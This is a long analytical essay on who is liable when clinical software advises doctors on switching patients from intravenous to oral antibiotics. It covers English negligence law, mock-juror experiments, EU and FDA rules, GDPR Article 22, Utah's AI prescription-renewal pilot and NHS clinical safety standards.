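Causation may be easier to prove when the switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics is late. If the line would have come out on day three and an infection entered through it on day five, the delay caused the infection. Joan would still have to show that the bacteria were not already there on day three and that she didn't need the line for another medicine, but laboratory results and her drug chart may be enough.

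Breach is much harder to prove. So many doctors switch late that the hospital could probably find experts to say that waiting until day five was acceptable. Joan's best answer would be *Bolitho*. If her notes say only "continue IV" and she met every national criterion for two days, a judge might find no logical basis for keeping her on the drip. Guidelines are evidence of good practice, but a doctor can depart from them for a good reason.

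*Bolitho* also bears on alerts that a doctor never reads. A doctor in that case failed to attend a small boy who was having trouble breathing. She said that even if she had come, she would not have put a tube into his windpipe, the treatment that would have saved him. The court therefore had to decide whether leaving the tube out would have been negligent. The claim failed because the court accepted expert evidence that it would not. If Joan's doctor never opened the alert but says he would have kept her on the drip anyway, Joan has to prove that keeping her on it would have been negligent, not just that he ignored the alert.

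She could also argue that the hospital made the alerts easy to ignore, for instance if it sent far too many, knew that its doctors had stopped reading them and did nothing about it.

Most late switches do much less harm than this. Joan might spend two more days in hospital with a sore arm and a higher risk of infection, but never get an infection. A court awards no damages for a risk that never materialises, and compensation for the two days and the sore arm would be far less than the cost of a contested claim. She may also never learn that she could have switched sooner. So the errors hospitals most want to reduce are the least likely to lead to a claim.

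### The American analysis of 2019

Patients in the United States must prove duty, breach and causation, as in England, but a lay jury usually decides whether the doctor was careless. According to Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, American courts traditionally asked whether a doctor had used the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have. Some states now ask what a reasonable physician would do. Each side brings its own experts and the jury chooses between them, though most claims settle before then.

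The best-known analysis of AI advice under these rules is *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019). They considered eight scenarios, which varied in whether the AI recommended standard care, whether its advice was correct, and whether the doctor followed it. Four scenarios ended in harm, and they expected liability in only two. In one, the AI correctly recommended standard care and the doctor gave something else. In the other, the AI wrongly recommended non-standard care and the doctor followed the advice.

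In both cases, the doctor had departed from standard care, so the AI's advice made no difference to who was liable. A doctor who wanted to be safe from liability would use AI only to confirm what she already planned to do. Price and colleagues saw this as a problem, Radiology Business reported, because AI that only confirms current practice can't improve it. According to HealthExec, they also expected courts to start accepting reliance on AI as a defence for non-standard care well before holding doctors liable for rejecting its advice.

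Applying this to Joan requires deciding what standard care is on day three. Under the national criteria, doctors should already be considering the switch by then, so advice to switch a patient who meets them matches standard care, at least on paper, and a doctor who ignores it departs from that standard. But a jury that heard what doctors actually do might conclude that waiting is standard too. The analysis works best when there is one accepted treatment, as with the dose of a cancer drug, and less well when official guidance and common practice differ.

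Sara Gerke still held in October 2025 that the safest use of AI is to confirm a doctor's own judgement, according to Medical Economics (2025). She added that jurors may come to see following AI as the reasonable choice even when its advice departs from standard care. The main change since 2019 is that researchers have tested how potential jurors react.

### Experiments with mock jurors

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. This leaves the law uncertain, and Huang and colleagues likewise called the division of liability between doctors, hospitals and suppliers unclear. Researchers have therefore invented cases and asked people to judge them.

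In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues recruited a representative sample of American adults and analysed answers from 1,356 who passed their checks. Each person read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend a drug dose. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a lower rating suggests a higher risk of liability.

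Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults, and in 2023 and 2024 with 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings.

| Participants | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted non-standard advice | Rejected non-standard advice |
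|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–2024 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The article prints one of the physicians' ratings as 60.07, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

Every group rated a doctor who rejected standard advice lower than one who accepted it. When the advice was non-standard, a doctor who rejected it and gave standard care was rated little or no better than one who accepted it. In 2020, participants even slightly preferred the doctor who accepted the unusual dose. That contradicts the prediction that standard care would protect the doctor.

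Tobia and colleagues conclude that jurors consider both whether the care was standard and whether the doctor followed the AI, which fits the American results well. Tacconelli and colleagues apply the same explanation to the German physicians, but the evidence there is weaker. The physicians rated accepting the AI's advice about equally whether it was standard or nonstandard, and the test for a combined effect was not significant (p = 0.23). They may simply have preferred doctors who followed the AI, but a sample of 248 is too small to tell.

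For a claim like Joan's, the physicians' ratings are probably the best guide of the four, because an English judge decides a clinical negligence claim without a jury, after hearing from medical experts. The physicians were about two thirds of a point more lenient than the American public, on average across the four scenarios.

### Whether ignoring advice is becoming riskier

Another American experiment found that people were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed something an AI had found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain case, 56% sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three quarters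 when the AI had found it.

Learning about the AI's error rate changed these verdicts. Some participants who judged the case in which the radiologist and the AI both missed the bleed also learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "all clear" results that are wrong. Only a third of them sided with the patient. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right until they are told otherwise. A hospital that had measured its system's error rates could likewise use them to defend a doctor who overrode it.

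Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's finding also affects how people judge liability. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, 2026) reports a similar brain case with 282 participants. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's finding already on display, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both versions, so the extra reading improved only how the decision looked to participants.

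A prescriber could do something similar by recording a view on the switch before opening the software's advice, as Kempt and Nagel suggest for second opinions. This might protect the prescriber in court, but nothing in the study suggests it would improve decisions. A doctor who has already written "continue IV" may be less willing to reconsider.

In the only repeated measurement, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice among American adults fell from 1.90 points in 2020 (1.14 standard deviations, a very large effect) to 0.71 in 2023 (about 0.44 standard deviations). These results therefore don't show that ignoring advice is becoming riskier. Differences in recruitment or question wording may explain some of the fall, so it is weak evidence of a trend. But it doesn't support the prediction by Tobia and colleagues that the incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI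 became more common. The radiology studies found large effects, but they used a different kind of case and measured each situation only once. The 2023 answers also predate today's much more capable systems.

Another reason not to apply the radiology results directly to the switch is that a bleed is visible on the scan, so jurors know that the AI was right and that the radiologist was less cautious than it was. A doctor who ignores advice to switch has chosen the option that most people regard as cautious, and often nobody can say who was right. A closer parallel is a doctor who moves Joan to tablets despite a red light on a system like Imperial's, and then sees her get worse. If jurors punish that more than an unnecessary wait, fear of liability will make doctors follow advice to wait and ignore advice to switch. None of these studies tested this.

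Software also creates a record. One of the ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about how documenting whether they accepted or rejected AI advice would affect their liability. The worry is reasonable, since a log can show that an alert about Joan appeared at 9.04 and that somebody dismissed it two seconds later. But a log can also protect the doctor. A note such as "vomited twice overnight, review tomorrow" is evidence that he had a logical reason before anyone knew the outcome.

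Jurors may also blame the software itself, which cannot pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 American participants divided fault among a victim, an AI system, its user and the organisation that deployed it. A third gave the system some of the blame. After learning that the system could not legally bear fault, they often moved its share to the user and the victim. In a hospital, the user is the doctor and the patient has seldom done anything to deserve blame, so more of the system's share might go to the doctor than in other cases.

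The same participants then learned how their percentages would translate into money. Under some American rules, a small change in the percentages greatly changes the payment, for example when a victim who is more than half at fault gets nothing. Knowing this rarely changed how participants divided the fault. Those who did change their answer tended to justify the change with a new argument or factual assumption unrelated to the rule.

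### Claims against the hospital and the maker

Joan would normally sue the NHS trust that employs her doctor rather than the doctor. She could also claim that the trust was negligent in its own right. If its managers knew that the software could not read the paper charts and did not tell the doctors, she could argue that a competent hospital would have warned them. She would not have to show that a doctor was careless for this claim, but she would need evidence about how the trust chose, tested and monitored the system, much of which only the trust and its supplier have.

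In the United States, many hospital doctors are not employees, so a patient may have to sue the doctor and the hospital separately. Tacconelli and colleagues note that their results do not show whether adopting an AI system increases a hospital's legal risk.

A patient who sues the maker for negligence must prove that it designed or tested the software carelessly. Under product liability, she must prove a defect but not carelessness. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes this kind of liability but defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is doubtful whether software that a hospital uses over the internet counts. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, announced a review of the Act in 2025.

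American courts have also been reluctant to treat software as a product. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, the maker of a drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A software company could argue that it told doctors about the system's limits and that they were responsible for checking Joan. That argument is weaker if the warning was somewhere doctors were unlikely to see it, such as page 40 of a manual.

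Moving more of the liability to doctors may not make them steadily more careful. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) analyses this with a mathematical model of a physician and an AI company. At intermediate levels of liability, the physician uses AI too little, because worry about liability dominates. At high levels, the company has a stronger incentive to make its product accurate, and the physician then uses it too much. The model has not been tested on real doctors.

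### The European directive and the clinician's final say

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, defines software as a product, including AI systems and software that a company supplies online. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and replaces a law from 1985. It doesn't apply to a patient in England, but a British company that sells its system in Germany will have to take account of it.

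If Joan were a patient in Germany and the software reached the market after that date, she would have to prove that it was defective, that she was harmed, and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the instructions, the foreseeable uses, and how any ability to keep learning affects the product. If Joan presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and Joan shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

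The directive may leave a gap, because it covers software but not mere information, such as the contents of an e-book. Under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021 that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. A software maker might compare its product's recommendations to that advice. The comparison seems weak, because the software calculates its recommendation from Joan's own data, and a fault in that calculation is a fault in the software.

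A doctor's power to refuse the advice could help the maker in two ways:

- **Defect.** The company can argue that people are entitled to expect less from software that only advises, especially if the instructions require a doctor to check its advice. Joan can reply that busy doctors will foreseeably accept some advice without checking, and that a safe product has to allow for this.
- **Causation.** The company can argue that the doctor's decision caused the harm, not the software. This is strongest when the doctor could see what was wrong, for instance because the screen said that the system had no information about vomiting. It is weak when the error was invisible to him.

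If the defect and the doctor's carelessness both caused the harm, Joan could still recover the full amount from the company under the directive. The company could then seek a share from the hospital under national law. The doctor's final say is therefore not a complete defence, though it gives the company more arguments against liability than it would have if the software changed prescriptions by itself.

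The company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict this defence. The defence might cover the unforeseeable error described earlier under responsibility gaps, in which case Joan would get nothing from the company.

### NHS indemnity and supplier contracts

If Joan wins her claim in England, her doctor will not normally pay the compensation. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS in England, pays compensation for clinical negligence from a scheme that trusts contribute to. A similar state scheme has covered family doctors since 2019. The liability that the doctors in Singapore placed on the prescriber is therefore mostly not a financial risk for an NHS employee.

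Doctors still have reasons to fear a claim. It can take years, and they may have to give evidence about a patient they harmed. The scheme also doesn't cover their defence before the General Medical Council, which can stop them from practising. A hospital that wants its doctors to switch patients sooner could remind them who pays, but they will still have some reasons for caution.

The scheme does not help a patient harmed by a product if no one at the hospital was negligent. Joan's claim would then be against the maker alone, and in England she might have to prove that the maker was careless.

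When the hospital and the maker are both at fault, the contract between them can determine who ultimately pays. Makers of clinical software often want terms that make the clinician responsible for every decision, require the hospital to check the output, and cap the maker's liability. Some contracts also require the hospital to reimburse the maker for patients' claims.

These terms don't bind Joan, who never signed the contract. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't use a contract or a notice to exclude its liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. The European directive also prevents companies from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. But the terms can shift the cost between the hospital and the supplier.

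Suppose a court awards Joan £400,000 and finds the hospital and the supplier equally at fault. If the hospital pays the whole amount, the law normally allows it to recover £200,000 from the supplier. But if their contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's licence fee of £50,000, the hospital recovers only that and bears the other £350,000. The supplier then has less reason to fix the error than if it had to pay its full share.

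Clinicians don't learn about a system's weaknesses from a clause that makes them responsible for its use. If the supplier knows that its system performs badly for patients on steroids, a term that requires doctors to check every recommendation doesn't help a doctor who doesn't know what to look for. A trust would get more protection from terms that oblige the supplier to disclose known weaknesses, report errors found at other hospitals, keep the logs that an investigator would need, and pay for harm caused by defects in the system.

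## Where the law separates advice from decision

Suppliers usually describe antibiotic switch software as advisory, and their contracts require clinicians to check its output. Regulators and courts don't have to accept that description. Medical device law determines whether a company must satisfy a regulator before selling the software, and data protection law restricts decisions about people made solely by computer. A doctor's signature on the order does not automatically exempt the software from either law.

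### Four criteria in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of drugs and devices, explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or a "pattern or signal" from equipment such as a heart monitor.
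2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables her to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion is the closest thing in American device law to a definition of advice. The FDA recommends that companies meet it by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software, which patients the data came from, and which inputs the software needs. The screen should also show what information is missing for the individual patient. For the man with pneumonia who had vomited overnight, it could have stated that the software had no information about vomiting.

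Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its output and because automation bias gets worse under time pressure. The switch can nearly always wait an hour, so urgency should not be an obstacle. But the FDA is considering the urgency of the task here, not the workload of the person doing it. A doctor with thirty recommendations to review in ten minutes has an average of twenty seconds for each, even if none is urgent.

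The criterion also concerns what the software is meant to let people do, whether or not they do it. Clinicians in the Imperial experiment seldom opened the AI's explanations, but that alone would not count against a product whose explanations were available and understandable. The FDA does note that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanations.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

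The FDA published a new version of its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with a slightly corrected version that removed leftover references to time-critical decisions. Urgency still counts under the fourth criterion.

The larger change, made on 6 January, concerns software that gives a single recommendation. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the previous guidance, from 2022, clearly treated software as a device if it gave the user one answer instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. The post describes the change as significant but "a bit confusing", because the FDA still says that a specific treatment output or directive fails the third criterion.

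The FDA has said it will not enforce the rules, but the software is still legally a device. The guidance does not bind the FDA, which could resume enforcement without new legislation. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that much of the earlier policy remains and concludes that the revision is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

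In one of its examples, the FDA says it would not enforce the rules against software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It would regulate the same software if it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose bacterial infections. The Taiwanese system that predicted resistance from mass spectrometry would probably be regulated too, even if doctors were free to ignore its predictions.

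### The traffic light and the ranked list under the American criteria

Neither of the London models was built for sale in the United States, but the legal problems each would face there are fairly easy to identify.

The short Imperial model and the UCL model both work from repeated measurements. The Imperial model uses the predictability of a patient's blood pressure over the whole stay, and the UCL model forecasts from 48 hours of vital signs. The FDA regards frequent readings from monitoring equipment as a pattern, but generally not routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters, and it accepts that there is a continuum in between. One of its examples of a regulated device is software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings from a patient's record to detect deterioration. In intensive care, both models would probably fail the first criterion. On an ordinary ward, where a nurse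 might take the measurements every four to six hours, I think they could pass or fail.

The traffic light's "do switch" also looks like a specific treatment directive. The FDA's new policy on single recommendations helps only if tablets are the one appropriate option, and in borderline cases the drip may be appropriate too.

The fourth criterion is also hard for the traffic light to meet. Its page of similar patients and influential measurements would help, but the FDA expects a recommendation to be based on information the intended user understands, and some of the model's inputs mean little to most doctors.

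The ranked list contains no treatment directive, but it doesn't fit the FDA's examples of exempt lists, because those rank the options for one patient and the UCL list ranks patients. It does better on independent review, since a doctor can look at the forecasts and the fixed ranges. The screen would have to show which measurements were missing, because the software counts a missing one as normal. The software would still be a device if it failed the first criterion, even if doctors fully understood the ranking.

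A simple alert like the one in Nijmegen has the best chance of exemption, because the FDA lists matching a patient's details to guidelines among the exempt functions. The criteria therefore favour short, readable rules over models that may perform better. Makers can still sell those models, but they have to comply with the device rules, which can include getting FDA clearance or approval first.

### Article 22 and the credit score

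Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people, including patients, a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that this is a prohibition in principle, so a person does not have to object before it applies.

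The Article allows exceptions, such as explicit consent, but they are narrower for health data. A hospital would need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in either case safeguards for her rights. Its ordinary permission to use her records for her care is not enough.

The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR seems to let an organisation avoid the rule easily by having someone approve whatever the computer produced. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that lawyers had long worried about this word. The EU's Court of Justice first considered the article's scope in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency how it had arrived at her score, and it gave her only a general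 outline, claiming trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, since lenders accepted or refused applicants.

The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two grounds for this. First, the German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Second, people would otherwise lose their protection. Article 22 decisions carry a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand that information only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA calculated its scores.

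### Whether SCHUFA reaches a score that doctors nearly always follow

Suppose Joan, the patient with pneumonia from the liability examples, is in a German hospital that uses a traffic light to advise doctors on when to switch patients off the drip. When the light is red, doctors there keep the patient on the drip 97% of the time. Joan's light is red, so she stays on the drip.

The argument for applying SCHUFA is that software has produced a number about Joan's health, and a red light leads to the same result in almost all cases. According to the National Law Review's summary of the ruling, the score doesn't have to trigger the outcome automatically, as long as the person is in fact ineligible because of it. By that reasoning, the doctor's power to overrule the light would matter no more than the bank's power to lend to someone with a bad score.

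One objection is that agreement is not the same as reliance. Suppose the software and the doctors are each right about 95% of patients and make their mistakes independently. They would agree on

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

of patients even if no doctor ever looked at the light. A figure of 97% suggests some influence on top of that, but it doesn't show that the doctors stopped judging. Their behaviour when the software is wrong would be better evidence, and the doctors in Nijmegen, who rejected the wrong notices, were clearly not just obeying. A hospital could also hide the light for a few weeks and see how often its doctors reached the same answer without it.

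The gap in protection is also smaller in a hospital. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, but a hospital normally both runs the software and treats the patient, so Joan can ask it about both. This objection is weaker if the supplier keeps the model's workings secret from the hospital, because Joan would then be in much the same position as the woman who wanted a loan.

One red light also probably doesn't affect Joan significantly enough. A refused loan is usually final for that application, while a doctor can reconsider the switch the next day. But a patient who gets a red light every morning for a week may spend several unnecessary days on the drip and catch an infection from the line, which is a serious effect by any ordinary standard.

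I doubt the ruling covers a score that doctors read alongside the patient's record, but it could well cover the same score on a ward where nobody reviews the patients it marks with a red light. The Court relied on how a bank actually used a score, so a hospital's best defence would be records of how its doctors used the score.

The ranked list recommends nothing, but the stewardship team does not consider the patients near the bottom. Skipping them is a more fully automated step than a doctor reading and accepting a red light. However, as long as the ward doctors still review those patients every day, being skipped probably affects them too little for Article 22 to apply.

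### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

British courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after Brexit. Parliament has since set its own test in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling includes using software to predict something about a person's health, as both of the London models do.

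The Act loosened the rules for many automated decisions, but much less for those that use health data. If such a decision is significant, it still generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a legal basis tied to a substantial public interest. Where automated decisions are allowed, people must be able to get information about them, give their view, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

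The Act does not precisely define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about what counts. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has long advised that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result and must do more than make a token gesture. A prescriber who signs thirty pre-filled orders without opening a record has the authority and competence but has not used them, so her involvement is hard to call meaningful. It would be meaningful if she opened each record and agreed with all thirty orders, even though the signed orders would be identical.

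This test, like Article 22, is hard to apply to late switches because they often happen without anyone making a decision. If a red light appears and the doctor never thinks about the switch, the drip continues under an order she signed three days earlier. A hospital could argue that there was no new decision for the law to apply to. That argument seems too convenient when the light is the reason she didn't think about the switch, but a patient would have trouble proving that it was.

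### When switch software is a medical device in Britain

A doctor's final say matters less to the separate question of whether the software is a medical device. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explains in its software guidance that decision support software is usually a device when it applies automated reasoning, which can be a simple calculation. Software that only provides information may not be a device, because the professional relies on her own knowledge. It may become one if it interprets data and the professional does not review the raw data herself.

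The European Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion in *Snitem* (2017). It ruled that prescribing software is a medical device if it compares a patient's details with drug information to detect interactions and excessive doses, even though the software does not act on the patient's body. The ruling predates Brexit and still carries weight in Britain.

UKHSA's decision aid would not become a medical device just because a hospital displayed the form on a screen. The traffic light almost certainly would be one if a company supplied it for choosing treatment, because it draws a conclusion from vital signs using calculations that no doctor can repeat. The ranked list is probably a device too. Its forecasts are easier to inspect, but it is meant to estimate how stable a patient will be, and a reviewer who sees only the top five names has not looked at the data for anyone else. The status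 of an alert like Nijmegen's is less certain. The MHRA may count it as a device because it applies fixed rules to laboratory results, though the FDA would probably exempt it.

### Utah's experiment with renewals by software

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let a company called Doctronic test software that goes further than any of these systems. A patient confirms her identity on a website and answers a chatbot's questions about her health and side effects, and the software checks a national pharmacy database for her existing prescription. The software is meant to renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy without a doctor, unless the case looks uncertain.

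In Utah, an AI system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a treatment or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists about 190 drugs for long-term use that the system can renew. The list excludes controlled substances, injections, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and short-course antibiotics.

Excluding antibiotics makes sense because a person who wants another week of them has either an infection that hasn't cleared or a new one, and either way someone needs to make a diagnosis. The exclusion would not by itself rule out antibiotics that people take for months to prevent infections. But Utah's scheme is not a precedent for switching a patient from intravenous to oral antibiotics, because the switch changes the treatment and the patient's condition may change by the evening.

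The scheme is also less automatic so far than its publicity suggests. Doctors are supposed to withdraw in three phases, though published accounts disagree on the details:

| Phase | What doctors review | Where accounts differ |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, says this covers the first 250 patients; Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug |
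| Two | Renewals that have already gone out | Healthesystems says all of them, for the next 1,000 patients; Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says a sample of 10% |
| Three | Random samples | |

In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon. But in October a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Until that changes, Doctronic's software makes recommendations, much like the systems for the switch.

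### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations. Out of 1,000 requests, that would be about 720 recommendations to renew, including about 65 that the first doctor did not approve and about 22 that neither doctor approved.

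The 97% approval rate is generous because only the disagreements went to a second doctor, whose opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also send some approved renewals to a second doctor. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review.

The software referred the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor. Reviewers thought 69% of its clinical referrals were appropriate and the other 31% overly cautious. The company says it can tune the system to approve more, which would suit patients waiting for their tablets. But an unnecessary referral takes a few minutes of a doctor's time and a wrong renewal could do much more harm, so 31% does not seem obviously too high.

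The reviewers also judged the cases on the information the software had gathered. The pharmacy database lists the drugs a patient collected, but not her latest kidney test or why a specialist told her to stop a tablet. So a doctor could consider a renewal carefully and approve it without knowing a crucial fact, like the junior doctor who did not see the paper chart. The state office considered requiring access to full medical records, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment. One reason was that the 22% of Utah adults without a regular primary care provider might lose access to the service if records were required.

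The office also argued that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of requests with limited individual review, and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. This is a fair point about the standard to set for software, and it also means some human prescribing would do badly on a test of meaningful involvement.

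According to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, after about three months the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Because doctors had checked every renewal, the safety record reflects the doctors and the software together and cannot show how the software would perform alone.

### Who is liable in Utah

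Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy protections, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The agreement does not stop an injured patient from suing. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes such agreements as "not quite a safe harbor from all liability", and Becker's Hospital Review reports that the company has taken out malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

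Doctronic's own terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the state office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims.

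In a letter of April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state kept the pilot going, pointing out that a physician was reviewing every refill, which will no longer be the case when phase two begins.

Federal law could still be an obstacle, because the FDA's guidance treats software as a device if it makes recommendations directly to patients. But the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

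### The same signature under different tests

Utah has since approved a second scheme, in which an app from Nolla Health chooses among eight acne creams and gels for people who have not been prescribed them before. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, review the next 400 patients' weekly after they go out, and then review at least 10% each month. Every prescription carries a clinician's name, even when no clinician has written or seen it.

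A regulator or a court can therefore learn very little from the name on an order. The table applies the American, European and British tests to three ways a name can come to be on an order.

| How the order came about | FDA's fourth criterion | Article 22 and the British test |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor reads the record, considers the software's advice and signs | Met if the software lets her review its basis | Not a solely automated decision |
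| A doctor signs thirty pre-filled orders unread | The same answer as in the row above, because the software is the same | Probably a solely automated decision |
| Software sends the order, and a doctor later checks one in ten | Not met, because no professional reviews the basis first | A solely automated decision |

The FDA is mainly concerned with whether a professional could judge the case, while the test in European and British data protection law depends on whether somebody actually did. A system that explains its advice well but that doctors always follow may be exempt from device regulation in America and still produce automated decisions in Germany. An opaque system may fail the FDA's test but fall outside Article 22 because doctors question its advice enough to make the decisions themselves.

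A supplier cannot make its software count as advice in any of these places just by writing "advisory" in the manual. By publishing what the software uses and leaves out, it can show that prescribers were able to judge the advice for themselves. Only the hospital can show that they did, and it needs to know how often they opened the record and how often they disagreed with the software.

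## Organising oversight in a hospital

To show that its prescribers judge the software's advice, an English hospital needs to arrange to collect the evidence, ideally before it signs a contract. Suppose a hospital with 550 inpatients is considering buying a system that advises when to switch patients from intravenous to oral antibiotics. At the national rate of 22%, about 120 of its inpatients are on intravenous antibiotics at any one time. Each morning the system would read their electronic records and recommend either tablets or another day on the drip, and a doctor would decide.

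### What to find out before buying

Two NHS standards cover the clinical safety of health IT in England, DCB0129 for the maker and DCB0160 for the hospital. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Under DCB0129, the maker keeps a hazard log of the ways its product could harm patients, writes a clinical safety case report setting out the evidence that the product is safe enough, and appoints a clinical safety officer. Under DCB0160, the hospital does the same for the way its own staff will use the product.

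NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* confirms that the software's maker and the hospital each need their own risk assessment. Both assessments are useful because the maker and the hospital know different things. The maker may have found that the software does badly for patients on steroids, but can't know that this hospital's nurses record vomiting on paper.

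Before signing, the hospital should ask for the maker's log and report, even if the product is registered as a medical device. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that the file required by the international standard for device risk is mainly for manufacturers and regulators. Many makers also put their own AI products in Class I, the lowest-risk category, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, so perhaps nobody outside the company has examined the product.

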